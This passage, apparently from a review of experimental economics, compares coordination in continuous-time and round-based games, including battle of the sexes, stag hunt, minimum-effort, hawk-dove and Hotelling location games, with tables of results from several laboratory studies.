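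An experiment without rounds supports the idea that too many possible schedules make sharing harder. In *Real-time tacit bargaining, payoff focality, and coordination complexity* (Luhan, Poulsen and Roos, 2017), 156 people played four-minute games in pairs. Players clicked on objects to claim them and earned an object's value for as long as they held it alone. If both claimed an object, neither earned anything from it. One game had a single object worth 20 to either player. Another had two objects, worth 16 and 4 to either player.

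The total to be shared was 20 in both games, and the fair and efficient result was 10 each. With one object, pairs could reach it if each player held the object half the time. With two, they could keep trading the larger object for the smaller, take turns holding both, or combine these arrangements. Pairs earned significantly more of the maximum with one object (74%) than with two (65%). They lost the rest almost entirely through disputes. The single object was in dispute 24% of the time, and the larger of the two objects 34% of the time.

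Still, in the game with two objects, a large majority of pairs took turns with the larger one, and only two or three kept to a fixed unequal split. That share is much higher than Zhao's 24%, partly because the two studies classify pairs differently. Luhan and colleagues would count a pair that shared equally but spent a third of the game in dispute as alternating, while Zhao would count it as uncoordinated. Some of the 53% of continuous-time pairs that Zhao could not classify were probably sharing this way.

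Luhan and colleagues' screen may also have helped, because it showed both players' total earnings and updated them every tenth of a second. A player who had fallen behind could claim the larger object until the totals were level, without agreeing on a turn length. Zhao's players saw charts of past choices and payoffs, which make it harder to judge who should get the next turn.

When a steady arrangement was reasonably good for both players, pairs often stayed with it. In one of Luhan and colleagues' games, the players could earn 9 and 15 by each keeping the object they valued more. To earn equal amounts, about 10.9 each, they had to let the first player hold both objects for three-elevenths of the time. Pairs spent 64% of the game at the 9–15 split. They may have thought it fair enough or found the alternative too complicated.

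### Alternation in rounds, with a way out

Recent work on games played in rounds suggests how strong the habit of alternating can be when rounds mark the time for players. *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 96 students at Tsinghua University played a battle of the sexes with a third option, a compromise that earned each player 100 if both chose it. Each of the two usual equilibria was worth 300 in total, divided 250 and 50, 220 and 80, or 180 and 120, depending on the group. Alternating between them therefore earned each player an average of 150 per round, 50% more than the compromise. After a practice phase, students played three sets of 20 rounds, with a new partner for each set.

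| Payoffs at the unequal equilibria | Rounds with any coordination | Rounds at the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 250 and 50 | 87% | 12% |
| 220 and 80 | 91% | 10% |
| 180 and 120 | 89% | 2% |

More pairs chose the compromise when the unequal equilibria were more unequal, which makes sense because the compromise then paid more than giving way. But alternation was the most common strategy in every group. The study is inconsistent about whether very unequal payoffs make alternation more or less common. Its statistical comparison shows less alternation with payoffs of 250 and 50 than with 220 and 80, but its summary of the result reverses the order.

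He and Wu (2020) found that a safe compromise with equal payoffs helps people who meet only once. When the same partners played repeatedly, it delayed alternation and reduced their total earnings.

Experience helped pairs to alternate, as it did in Zhao's rounds. Pairs in which both players had alternated with an earlier partner were more likely to alternate than pairs in which neither had. When payoffs were most unequal, the pairs that alternated also started sooner with each change of partner. A player who has learned the pattern can use it with a stranger because everyone's turn lasts one round.

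The pairs in this experiment coordinated much more often than Zhao's (2020) pairs did in rounds, and the compromise does not explain the difference. They chose one of the two unequal equilibria 88% of the time with payoffs of 180 and 120, while Zhao's pairs were at an equilibrium 71% of the time with payoffs of 400 and 280, which is nearly the same ratio. The players, instructions and amount of practice all differed, so the gap has no single obvious cause. But if people in rounds can coordinate this well, continuous time can improve coordination only a little.

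Some of the pairs with payoffs of 180 and 120 behaved more like Zhao's continuous-time players. A few stayed at one player's favourite outcome almost throughout. Others started that way until the lower earner switched around rounds 11 to 13, and the partner gave way after one or two rounds of mismatch. The same kind of challenge produced most swaps in continuous time. When play is in rounds, it seems to appear if the lower payoff is high enough for a player to tolerate for a while, and the halfway point is then an obvious time to swap.

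In one of Luhan and colleagues' continuous-time games, two players could compromise by holding one object each in a way that paid them both 8. They could instead earn 10 each if one player always kept the less valuable object and the two took turns with the other. Pairs spent 35% of the game at the compromise, while the Tsinghua students spent only 2% to 12% of rounds at theirs. The games are too different for a close comparison, because the Tsinghua students' compromise paid a third less than alternating, while this one paid only a fifth less, and these players' route to an equal and efficient split was more complicated. Still, we would expect a difference in this direction if having no rounds to time the swaps made alternating harder, since players can keep a fixed arrangement without agreeing when to swap.

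## Stag hunt and minimum-effort games

In a stag hunt or a minimum-effort game, all the players like the same equilibrium best, so nobody has to give way or take turns. Only doubt about the others keeps them from aiming for it. Real-time play lets players watch each other, so it should help more here than in the battle of the sexes. The evidence for pairs suggests that it does, though most of that evidence comes from one experiment with 42 people. The results for groups conflict. In one experiment, most groups whose members could all watch each other reached the best equilibrium, but in another, continuous time made no significant difference.

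### Pairs hunting stag

Zhao ran the stag hunt in autumn 2018 with a separate group of 42 players. It used the same design as that year's battle of the sexes, with one-minute games played either in continuous time with flow payoffs or in ten six-second rounds. The table covers the two-action games and again leaves out early play. A player who hunted stag alone always earned nothing.

| Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | Hare while partner hunts stag | At stag, continuous | At stag, rounds | At hare, continuous | At hare, rounds |
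|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 120 | 420 | 81% | 63% | 11% | 21% |
| 450 | 200 | 400 | 80% | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| 450 | 400 | 350 | 67% | 43% | 27% | 47% |

Continuous time raised the share of time spent at the better equilibrium by 18 to 24 percentage points. The increase was just as large in the last version, even though a leader has the least to gain there. As the earlier break-even example showed, a player in that version should lead in six-second rounds only if the partner is almost certain to follow.

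The shares also imply how much the players earned. In the last version, pairs averaged about 400 points in rounds, no more than if both players had always hunted hare, and about 420 in continuous time. In the other two versions, pairs averaged about 340 points in rounds and about 400 in continuous time.

In the slider games, pairs were at the better equilibrium 58% to 64% of the time in continuous time and 37% to 43% in rounds. This gain was about as large as with two actions, but nearly all of it came from fewer mismatches, since pairs spent about as much time at hare under both protocols. With two actions, at least half of the gain came from pairs spending less time at hare.

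Zhao's statistical evidence is weaker than these gaps suggest. The tests cover only the slider games with the middle row of payoffs. There, the effect of continuous time on reaching the better equilibrium is significant only at the 10% level, and its effect on reaching either equilibrium at the 5% level. Zhao reports no separate test for the two-action games, where the gap in that row was larger.

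The regression estimates imply that in continuous time, 91 of 126 two-action pairs hunted stag at least three-quarters of the time, compared with 65 of 126 in rounds. If the pairings were independent, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand experiments. But they were not independent, because the same 42 people made up all of them, with six pairings each under each protocol. Still, the difference had the same direction with all three sets of payoffs, with and without the slider. Continuous time probably helps pairs in a stag hunt, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

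The order of the games may have made the benefit of continuous time look smaller than it was. As in the battle of the sexes, all the games in rounds that Zhao analysed came after twelve games in continuous time. If that experience carries over to rounds in a stag hunt, as it did in Cheng and Zhao's prisoner's dilemma, people who had played only in rounds would have hunted stag less often than these players did.

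### Six people watching each other

The minimum-effort game is the best-known case of coordination failure. *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether group members would coordinate better if they could watch each other. In the experiment, 180 students played ten 60-second rounds in 30 fixed groups of six. Everyone started each round at effort 1 and could move up or down at any time, but only their effort at the end of the minute counted. Each member then earned 60 cents, plus 25 cents for each unit of the group's minimum effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.65, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 75 cents. A member who chose 7 when the group's minimum was 1 earned only 15 cents.

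In ten of the 30 groups, members saw everyone's effort as it changed. In another ten, members were placed in a virtual circle and saw only their two neighbours' effort. In the last ten, members saw nobody's effort until the minute was over. All groups played the same number of rounds, were equally free to change their choices, and learned everyone's final choice after each round, so the conditions differed only in what players could see during the minute.

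| | Saw everyone | Saw two neighbours | Saw nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the best equilibrium | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mean minimum effort, all rounds | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Mean minimum effort, last five rounds | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Wasted effort per round | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Earnings per person | $12.37 | $10.00 | $8.86 |

Wasted effort is the total number of units by which the six members exceeded their group's minimum. A player would have earned $16.50 in ten rounds if everyone had always chosen 7, and $7.50 if everyone had always chosen 1. The paper reports earnings of $8.59 for the groups that saw nobody, but its own effort data give $8.86, which also fits their reported efficiency of 45%.

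With only ten groups in each condition, the counts in the first row are weak evidence. If seeing everyone made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of at least eight to five in the expected direction about one time in six. The minimum-effort figures are more convincing. Deck and Nikiforakis used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Groups that saw everyone did better than groups that saw nobody (*p* = 0.017). They also did better than groups that saw two neighbours, but that difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.051). Both differences were clearer in the last five rounds.

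One group shows how watching could help. In the first round, five of its members had reached effort 7 within 11 seconds, but the sixth stayed at 1. By the twentieth second, many of the others had lowered their effort again. The same thing happened in the second and third rounds. In the fourth, the sixth member moved up to 7 after ten seconds, and the group stayed at the best equilibrium for the rest of the experiment. The five lost no money on their three failed attempts because they lowered their effort before the minute ended. In an ordinary round, each attempt would have left them with 15 cents.

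Other groups whose members could see everyone improved just as abruptly. None took more than three rounds to go from its lowest minimum to full effort by everyone, whereas successful groups whose members could see nobody usually improved gradually. In both groups that failed, one member seems to have kept lowering their effort shortly before the minute ended.

These groups did better than the theory of revision games guarantees. Calcagno and colleagues' measure of how far players' interests diverge is about 1.67 for this game. Their guarantee applies to six players only if that value is below 1.25. At 1.67, it applies to groups of at most three.

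### Why seeing two neighbours didn't help

Deck and Nikiforakis had expected information to travel around the circle. A player who sees a neighbour choose a high effort might infer that the neighbour's other neighbour has also chosen one. But the neighbour might equally be trying to encourage someone still choosing an effort of 1. Deck and Nikiforakis call this doubt about what a neighbour's choice means "information uncertainty".

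By a rough calculation, seeing only the two neighbours' choices can do little to reassure a player. Suppose each of the others will end the round at either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then the better bet if the chance that all five others choose 7 is above 40%. A player who sees nobody and assumes the others choose independently needs to be about 83% sure of each. A player who sees both neighbours at 7 and trusts them to stay there still needs to be about 74% sure of each of the three unseen members.

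The neighbours might not stay there, either. In the fourth round of one circle group, all six members had reached 7. With three seconds left, one dropped. The two neighbours saw this and dropped too, and then their neighbours reacted. By the end of the round, four members had fallen to 1 and a fifth was on the way down. The sixth, who sat directly opposite the first, had no time to react. The same group had similar collapses in the fifth and ninth rounds.

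Deck and Nikiforakis compare these panics to bank runs. In the first five rounds, effort fell in the last ten seconds in every group with a full or partial view of the others. In the last five rounds, it still fell in eight of the ten circle groups, but in only two of the groups that saw everyone. People who saw everyone seem to have learned that a group that had reached the top effort level would stay there. People in a circle could not observe this directly, and each failure gave them another reason to distrust a neighbour's high effort.

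With their partial view, circle groups wasted less effort than groups that saw nobody, and those that succeeded reached the highest effort faster. But matching one's neighbours helps a group only when those neighbours are raising their effort, and five of the ten circle groups collapsed to the lowest effort.

### When waiting costs money

A later experiment, Leng, Friesen and colleagues' *A minimum effort coordination game experiment in continuous time* (2017), also used ten periods of 60 seconds but found no significant difference between continuous and discrete time in how well groups coordinated. Showing players everyone's effort, instead of only the group's minimum, raised average effort in continuous time but not in discrete time. Minimum effort in continuous time was also substantially higher when players saw everyone's effort, but that difference was not statistically significant.

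Deck and Nikiforakis paid players only for their final choice, whereas Leng and colleagues' players could change their effort every 0.3 seconds and earned a flow payoff, according to *Do we all coordinate in the long run?* (Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe, 2023). With flow payoffs, a player who raises effort first loses money until the others follow.

Suppose Deck and Nikiforakis had paid the same amounts continuously, second by second. In a group stuck at effort 1, a member who moved up to 7 would lose one cent a second. Once all the others had followed, everyone would earn 1.5 cents a second more than at effort 1. A leader who had to wait ten seconds for the others would lose 10 cents and recover it less than seven seconds after they joined, so leading would still be a reasonable gamble.

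Following a leader is a harder decision in a group than in a pair. In a two-player stag hunt, the partner earns more as soon as they follow. In a group of six, the second, third, fourth and fifth players to move up each lose a cent a second, as the leader does, until the last player joins them. Only the last player gains immediately, because that move raises the minimum, so everyone would prefer to move last. This could explain why flow payoffs did not prevent Zhao's pairs from hunting stag but might hold back a group. When only the final choice counts, no player loses money by moving up early.

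The information players receive also matters. If they see only the group's minimum effort, they can't tell when someone else has raised their effort until the lowest member moves up. Leng and colleagues found that under these conditions players rarely raised their efforts together within a period. Showing every member's effort lets the group see when one player takes the lead, which is consistent with the higher average effort. The minimum is harder to raise because a single member can hold it down.

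Most of the substantial changes in effort came at the start of a new period. Leng and colleagues used this restart effect to explain why continuous time did not help more. A new period gave all the members the same moment to try again, and at other times they rarely moved together, so Gärtner and colleagues suggest that the game is better understood as ten rounds than as a very large number of them. The beat that helped Zhao's pairs take turns in the battle of the sexes may work similarly, because people can use it to predict when others will move.

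How players were paid is only a possible explanation for the different results, because the two experiments also had different comparison groups. Deck and Nikiforakis's players could revise their choices under every condition. The cleanest test would be to repeat their experiment, changing only the payment to flow payoffs.

### Full view, poor coordination

A group can fail to coordinate even if its members can see one another's moves. In *Group Stratification and Coordination Failure in a Continuous N-Player Stag Hunt* (Frey and Goldstone, 2010), 43 students played in 12 groups of two to six. Each group shared a board with twelve tiles, and each tile required between one and five players. Once enough players were on a tile, a timer counted down for two or ten seconds, and then everyone on the tile collected points. If too many players left before the countdown ended, the timer reset. Players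 could move at any time and saw where everyone was.

Tiles that required more players gave more points. A five-player tile gave each player 5 points in some rounds and 25 in others, while a one-player tile always gave 1 point. The best plan was for the whole group to keep returning to a single tile that required all of them, but the safest was for each player to collect alone.

Frey and Goldstone measured efficiency on a scale where 0% means that everyone collected alone throughout and 100% means that the whole group always worked together. With the lower payoffs, groups scored −5% with the slow timer and −3% with the fast one, so they would have earned more by collecting alone. With the higher payoffs, they scored only 9%. Players kept offering to work together, but too few others accepted. The tiles they waited on required 2.5 players on average, while the tiles they collected from required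 2.1. Coordination also got slightly worse in the second half of the experiment. One of the four pairs was coordinating almost perfectly by the end, and it was the only clear success.

Frey and Goldstone suspected that real-time play itself might have made coordination harder, because players had to decide when to act as well as what to do. They ran no sessions in rounds, so they could not check this. Other features of the design may have contributed. A player waiting for others earned nothing, but could have collected a point alone every four seconds when the timer was fast. The board also had several tiles of the same kind, so players who wanted to cooperate still had to pick the same one.

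It also let players cooperate without the whole group. Three people in a group of five could use a tile for three and leave the others out. Over time, players became more selective about whom they spent time with. A minimum-effort game doesn't allow this kind of partial cooperation, because one person's low effort hurts everybody.

The students received course credit whatever their score, so they risked only points. The experiment had 12 groups of five different sizes, too few to show how coordination changes with group size. But it shows that a full view and quick responses are not enough to make a group coordinate.

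### Is watching a kind of communication?

In Deck and Nikiforakis's experiment, a player's choices before the end of the minute were in effect messages that cost nothing, bound nobody, and showed the others what the player hoped to do. Economists call such messages cheap talk, and many experiments have found that it helps people coordinate. In Oprea and colleagues' public-goods game, free chat made a larger difference than continuous time alone.

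If the benefit comes from communication, it should appear even when players exchange only messages in real time and choose their efforts afterwards. Toku, Shichijo and Ogawa (2022) tested this in *The effect of continuous-time cheap talk in the experimental minimum effort game*. Players who could watch everyone's messages and keep changing their own before each choice chose higher efforts than players who could send only one message. They gained from seeing the others' intentions and being able to respond more than once, not from trying out a real effort and taking it back, since the actual choices came later.

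Seeing others' provisional choices only once may help less. In *Coordination via delay*, Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023) studied groups of four who chose between a risky and a safe action. The risky action paid 55 points if all four chose it and 5 otherwise, while the safe one always paid 45. In one version, players made a provisional choice, saw how many others had chosen each action, and then made their final choice. These groups reached the best outcome more often than groups that chose only once, but the difference was not statistically significant. The game was also harder, because the risk was worth taking only if a player was at least 80% sure that all the others would take it, compared with 40% in Deck and Nikiforakis's game. The weaker effect could therefore be due to the payoffs rather than to seeing the choices only once.

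The main weakness of cheap talk is that people can go back on it, which is how the last-second panics started. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, addressed this by making players' messages gradually more binding. Players in a minimum-effort game announced their efforts and could revise them before the final payoff, but chances to revise came at random, so any announcement might be final. This design follows the logic of revision games, and in theory it leads only to the best equilibrium. In the experiment, it raised earnings and produced more efficient outcomes than several forms of non-binding communication.

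This result complicates the case for letting players change their choices freely. People are more willing to lead when they can take back an offer, but the offer is then less convincing. Avoyan and Ramos's players could usually withdraw an early offer, while a late one was likely to stand. In Deck and Nikiforakis's experiment, players could easily withdraw an offer until the last second or two.

### Letting people wait

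Jin and colleagues found that the effect of letting players respond to others' choices depends on which choices they can take back. In the main version, players could either commit to the safe action immediately or wait. Those who waited learned whether anyone had chosen the safe action, then made their own choice.

Waiting can reveal what a player intends to do, by the following reasoning:

1. A player who waits and learns that someone has already chosen the safe action will choose it too, because the risky one can then pay only 5.
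2. A player who intends to choose the safe action whatever happens has no reason to wait. It pays 45 either way, and waiting could mislead the others into taking the risk and earning 5. Anyone who cares even slightly about the others will therefore choose it immediately.
3. If nobody has chosen the safe action by the end of the waiting stage, everyone who waited must intend to take the risk, so the risk is worth taking.

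The second step depends on people not wanting to harm others when they gain nothing from it. Of the 160 participants Jin and colleagues tested, 90% preferred to give a stranger 15 points instead of 5 at no cost to themselves, and predicted that another participant would do the same.

In groups that stayed together for 15 rounds, all four members took the risk in 14% of rounds when they could choose only once per round, and in more than 60% when they had the option to wait. Without that option, players earned an average of 42.4 points per round, less than the 45 that everyone could have had by always playing safe. With it, they earned 49.6. More than 70% of players used the strategy that follows from the reasoning, while about 10% waited and then played safe anyway.

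When groups changed every round, they almost never reached the best outcome without the option and reached it more often with it. But the option also left more people taking the risk alone, and it did not significantly raise earnings. Players who expect to meet again have another reason to wait, because they can learn how the others behave.

Jin and colleagues also tried the opposite arrangement, in which players could commit early to the risky action but not to the safe one. Committing is the strongest signal a leader can send, and in a pair it should be enough, because the other player then does best to follow. In groups of four, this arrangement worked less well than making the safe choice final. The most common strategy was to wait and take the risk only if all three others had already committed to it, but if everyone does this, nobody goes first.

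The same difficulty would arise with flow payoffs, since only the last player to follow gains immediately. The option to wait avoids it because nobody has to lead. All four players show their willingness at the same time by not playing safe, and they take the risk only after seeing that nobody has backed out.

These experiments used two-stage rounds, so they do not show how groups behave when everyone can move continuously. They do suggest that a single well-timed chance to see what others have done can provide some of the benefit of real-time play. In ordinary continuous time, players can reverse either action, so someone who has avoided the safe choice so far may still make it later, and not backing out is a weaker signal than in these experiments.

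### More rounds or faster responses

Cutting the same period of play into shorter rounds lets people respond sooner, but it also gives them more rounds to learn in and makes each one matter less. If more rounds help by themselves, some of the apparent benefit of moving towards continuous time doesn't come from seeing others' choices or reacting quickly.

The main evidence that more, shorter rounds help groups coordinate comes from an experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998), which Gärtner and colleagues describe. Groups of eight played a minimum-effort game for 10 rounds of 90 seconds, 30 rounds of 30 seconds or 90 rounds of 10 seconds. The total time and the total amount at stake were the same in all three versions. One of the six groups with 10 rounds reached the best equilibrium, compared with three of six with 30 rounds and five of six with 90.

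Gärtner and colleagues did not reproduce this improvement in a larger experiment. They had 78 groups of four in Copenhagen play either 10 or 50 rounds, and varied the stakes per round separately. Three of the 38 groups with 10 rounds reached the best equilibrium, as did four of the 40 groups with 50 rounds. Lowering the stakes made players change their choices more often but did not improve coordination. The experiment was large enough to almost certainly detect an effect as large as the one in 1998.

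From the second round on, the players in 1998 behaved differently from those in Gärtner and colleagues' 50-round games. In the 90-round games of 1998, members who had chosen the group's lowest effort raised it in the next round 62% of the time. In Gärtner and colleagues' games, they did so only 8% or 19% of the time, depending on the stakes, and players who had chosen more than the minimum were much quicker to lower their effort.

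Part of the reason may be that the 1998 experiment was closer to continuous time in two other ways. Players could revise their choice until the round ended, and if they did nothing, their previous choice stayed in force. A member who had moved up therefore stayed there by default while the others caught up. In Copenhagen, players had to make a new choice every round and could not change it. The Copenhagen payoffs also made high effort riskier than in Deck and Nikiforakis's game, so the result does not prove that extra rounds never help.

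The Copenhagen result weakens the idea that groups fail mainly because leaders have to give up too much of their earnings. With 50 rounds instead of 10, a player who leads for one round gives up a fifth as large a share of what they could earn in the whole game, yet the Copenhagen groups did no better. These players learned only their own earnings and the group's minimum after each round, as in Leng and colleagues' less informative condition, so they could not see who was leading or how many had followed.

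The number of rounds cannot explain Deck and Nikiforakis's result, because all their groups played ten. It could explain part of the difference in Zhao's stag hunt, where a minute of continuous play gave pairs many more chances to adjust than ten rounds did. Adding more rounds of the same length would test this better than comparing ten long rounds with ten short ones, which would not settle the question because a leader gives up a tenth of the game in both. If pairs given more rounds hunted stag as often as they did in continuous time, the extra chances to adjust would be enough to explain the gain. If they did not, the speed of the partner's response would also matter.

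## Convergence in larger groups: hawk-dove and location games

In a stag hunt or a minimum-effort game, a group succeeds when all its members do the same thing. In other games, members have to split between different choices, as sellers do when they spread out along a street. Groups playing such games in continuous time have often moved towards an equilibrium, and in one location game they did so while groups playing in rounds did not. But in one of these equilibria players missed out on almost half of the possible earnings, and another heavily favoured one side.

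### Fighting or giving way

Biologists use the hawk-dove game to study animals competing for a resource. Each player either fights for it (hawk) or gives way (dove). Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, set the value of the resource at 12 and the cost of a fight at 18, and added 3 to every payoff:

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0, 0 | 15, 3 |
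| **Dove** | 3, 15 | 9, 9 |

As in the Battle of the Exes, each player does best by choosing differently from the other. Against a hawk, a player earns 3 by choosing dove and nothing by choosing hawk. Against a dove, a player earns 15 by choosing hawk and 9 by choosing dove. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, each with unequal payoffs, and a mixed one in which each player chooses hawk with probability 2/3.

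The exes earn nothing if both give way, but two doves earn the same total as a hawk and a dove, and share it equally. Two doves are not at an equilibrium, because either could gain 6 by switching to hawk.

| Outcome | Average payoff | Efficiency | Equal? | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doves | 9 | 100% | Yes | No |
| A hawk and a dove | 9 | 100% | No | Yes |
| Each plays hawk with probability 2/3 | 5 | 56% | Yes, on average | Yes |

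Unless players take turns, no equilibrium of this game is both efficient and fair.

### Why the number of groups matters

In a larger group, the outcome depends on who plays against whom. Let *s* be the share of hawks among a player's opponents. On average, a hawk earns 15(1 − *s*) and a dove earns 9 − 6*s*, so a hawk earns 6 − 9*s* more than a dove. This difference is positive when *s* is below two-thirds and negative when it is above.

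Replicator dynamics is a model of how a group changes when people respond to such differences. A choice becomes more common at a rate that depends on how much more it earns than the group's average. In biology the successful have more offspring, while among people the same pattern can arise if they imitate those who earn more. If everyone in one large group plays against everyone else, the share of hawks changes at the rate

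d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*)(6 − 9*s*).

When half the group are hawks, hawks earn 7.5 and doves 6, so the share of hawks rises. When 80% are hawks, hawks earn 3 and doves 4.2, so the share falls. Any group that starts with both hawks and doves ends up with two-thirds hawks.

Now suppose there are two groups, and people play only against members of the other one. Each group's growth rate then depends on the other group's share of hawks:

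d*s*₁/d*t* = *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)(6 − 9*s*₂)

d*s*₂/d*t* = *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)(6 − 9*s*₁)

If both groups are exactly two-thirds hawk, nothing changes. Suppose instead that 70% of the first group and 60% of the second are hawks. Members of the first group then face 60% hawks, so they earn 6 from hawk and 5.4 from dove, and more of them become hawks. Members of the second group face 70% hawks, so they earn 4.5 from hawk and 4.8 from dove, and more of them become doves. Each change strengthens the other, until the first group is all hawk and earns 15 each while the second is all dove and earns 3 each. The mixed equilibrium is now unstable, even though the payoffs are the same as before.

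### Two minutes of hawk-dove

Oprea and colleagues tested both predictions with 94 students in eight sessions. Each session had twenty 120-second periods, in which players could switch actions at any time and earned a flow payoff against the average choice of their opponents. The computer chose everyone's starting action at random. All the players in a session formed one group for ten periods and two groups of five or six for the other ten. The instructions mentioned both possibilities, but players never learned which applied, so they could not deliberately adopt a role for their group.

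The table shows the estimated state at the end of a period, with predictions in brackets. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone earns the same.

| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Players choosing hawk | 69% (67%) | 58% (50%) |
| Gap in hawk play between the two sides | 23 points (21) | 60 points (100) |
| Efficiency | 55% (56%) | 77% (100%) |
| Gini coefficient | 0.04 (0) | 0.28 (0.33) |

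In the one-group periods, the two sides were the same people with labels that had no effect. Two sides of six people each would differ by about 21 points by chance.

The single groups reached the mixed equilibrium within seconds, and everyone earned less than they would have if all players had kept their random starting choices. Those choices earned 75% of the maximum, but efficiency fell to about 55% almost at once as players responded to their incentives.

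Fast responses sustained cooperation between pairs in the prisoner's dilemma but did not keep these groups at dove. The payoffs may explain the difference. If all 12 players are doves and one switches to hawk, that player's earnings rise from 9 to 15. At least five of the other 11 would have to switch before the first one earned less than 9. In a pair, one opponent's switch would cut the hawk's earnings to zero.

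The groups reached the mixed equilibrium even though many players specialised, some mostly in hawk and others mostly in dove, instead of mixing in the equilibrium proportions themselves. Only about 60% were making the better-paying choice at any moment, but once the two choices paid nearly the same, players had little to gain by switching.

With two groups, play moved towards an unequal equilibrium without fully reaching it. On average, one or two players in the more dovish group still chose hawk, and about one in the more hawkish group chose dove. Close to the equilibrium, a wrong choice loses a member of the hawkish group 6 but a member of the dovish group only 3. Members of the dovish group therefore had less reason to conform, and some may have hoped to make the other side back down. Hawk play also rose sharply at the start of each period and then declined, especially in later periods.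 Oprea and colleagues suggest that players were pursuing vendettas, which faded as losses from fighting mounted.

Which group got the better position depended partly on luck. The random starting choices sometimes put the groups on opposite sides of the two-thirds mark. When this favoured the group that had been more hawkish at the end of the previous period, that group finished more hawkish again in 17 of 19 periods. When it favoured the other group, the previously more hawkish group kept its position in only 9 of 20. Overall, the same group finished more hawkish again in 42 of the 58 periods in this analysis. The groups often kept an unequal arrangement, as did the battle of the sexes pairs that stayed at one player's favourite equilibrium, but the players in these groups had no practical way to agree on turns.

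### Between one group and two

People often compete both within their own group and with outsiders, as when traders bargain with neighbours and with visitors from another village. In *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016) kept the same payoffs but varied *κ*, the weight given to play against the other group. Players face only their own group at *κ* = 0 and only the other group at *κ* = 1.

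Suppose one group is slightly more hawkish. If its members mostly face each other, they meet more hawks than the other group does, so playing hawk earns them less and the difference between the groups shrinks. The difference grows if they mostly face the other group, because they then meet fewer hawks. The mixed equilibrium should therefore become unstable once *κ* exceeds 1/2.

A complete split, with one group all hawk and the other all dove, requires more contact between the groups. The doves then meet hawks with weight *κ*, and dove gives them a higher payoff than hawk only if *κ* is above 2/3. When *κ* is between 1/2 and 2/3, one group should be all hawk while the other contains both hawks and doves. At *κ* = 0.6, for example, one-sixth of the mixed group should play hawk.

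The experiment had six sessions, each with two groups of 12. Every participant played for 210 seconds at each of six values of *κ*, in an order that varied between sessions. The table shows the difference in hawk play between the groups over the last minute.

| *κ* | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 points | 0 to 13 points |
| 0.6 | 83 points | About 15 points in three sessions; 31, 37 and 65 in the others |
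| 0.8 | 100 points | 45 points in one session; 70 to 95 in the others |
| 1 | 100 points | 93 points on average |

In all six sessions, the gap widened when *κ* rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and again when it rose to 0.8. The theory predicts this direction well, but not the exact point at which groups split. At 0.8, the groups in some sessions switched several times which one was more hawkish. This fits Benndorf and colleagues' view that people in the dovish group were trying to push play towards the equilibrium they preferred.

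Where the theory predicted that players would mix, choosing hawk two-thirds of the time, they chose it somewhat less often. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, explain both this and the incomplete splits by assuming that people sometimes choose the option that pays less. Such errors move the share of hawks towards one-half, whether the predicted share is two-thirds, all or none. In a later experiment with 48 variants of such games, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) again found that the theory was largely right, with some systematic deviations.

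At *κ* = 1, the groups separated much more than in the earlier experiment. They had 90 seconds longer, they were twice as large, and their screens showed what each group was doing. Any of these differences could have helped.

### Was it the continuous time?

None of these hawk-dove experiments had a comparison group playing in rounds. They show that groups can approach equilibrium in continuous time, but not that the same groups would have failed to do so in rounds.

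The case for continuous time rests on older studies that Oprea and colleagues summarise. In an experiment Friedman published in 1996, hawk-dove games lasted 10 to 16 rounds, and two-group play came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in only 14% of cases. Van Huyck and others had found weak convergence with two groups, and none with one, in a related game with up to 70 rounds. But the payoffs differed between the studies, and players in rounds had far fewer chances to adjust. The continuous-time groups were also further from equilibrium than the comparison suggests, as they too were usually two or three players short of a complete split.

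### Four sellers on a street

An experiment with a location game compares continuous time and rounds directly. In Hotelling's 1929 model, sellers choose where to stand on a street, and customers, who live evenly along it, buy from the nearest seller. With four sellers and a street of length 1, two stand at 1/4 and two at 3/4 in the pure equilibrium, and each serves a quarter of the customers. A seller who moved between the two pairs would still serve a quarter, and one who moved towards the nearer end would serve less.

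Four sellers can split evenly between the two places in six ways and, as with the exes, nothing in the game determines who goes where. However, total sales are the same wherever the sellers stand, so the group loses nothing by failing to settle. The game therefore has only part of what makes coordination games difficult.

Huck, Müller and Vriend (2002), in *The East End, the West End, and King's Cross*, found that four sellers did not settle at this equilibrium. They clustered around the two predicted locations but also at the midpoint, which they chose more often over time. Kephart and Friedman (2015), in *Hotelling revisits the lab*, found largely the same result when players moved in rounds, but players converged clearly towards the equilibrium when they could move at any time.

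One reason may be that sellers playing in rounds move simultaneously. Suppose three sellers are at 1/4 and one is at 3/4. Each of the three serves a sixth of the customers and could serve a quarter by moving alone to 3/4. In rounds, all three may move at once, which leaves all four at 3/4. In continuous time, one seller can move first, and the other two then have no reason to follow.

The equilibrium is fair to the sellers, but their customers travel an average of 1/8 of the street, twice as far as they would with sellers at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. EconPort, an economics teaching site, describes the same problem with two sellers. Customers travel least when the sellers are at 1/4 and 3/4, but each seller can gain sales by moving inwards, so both end up in the middle.

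### When play does not settle, or settles elsewhere

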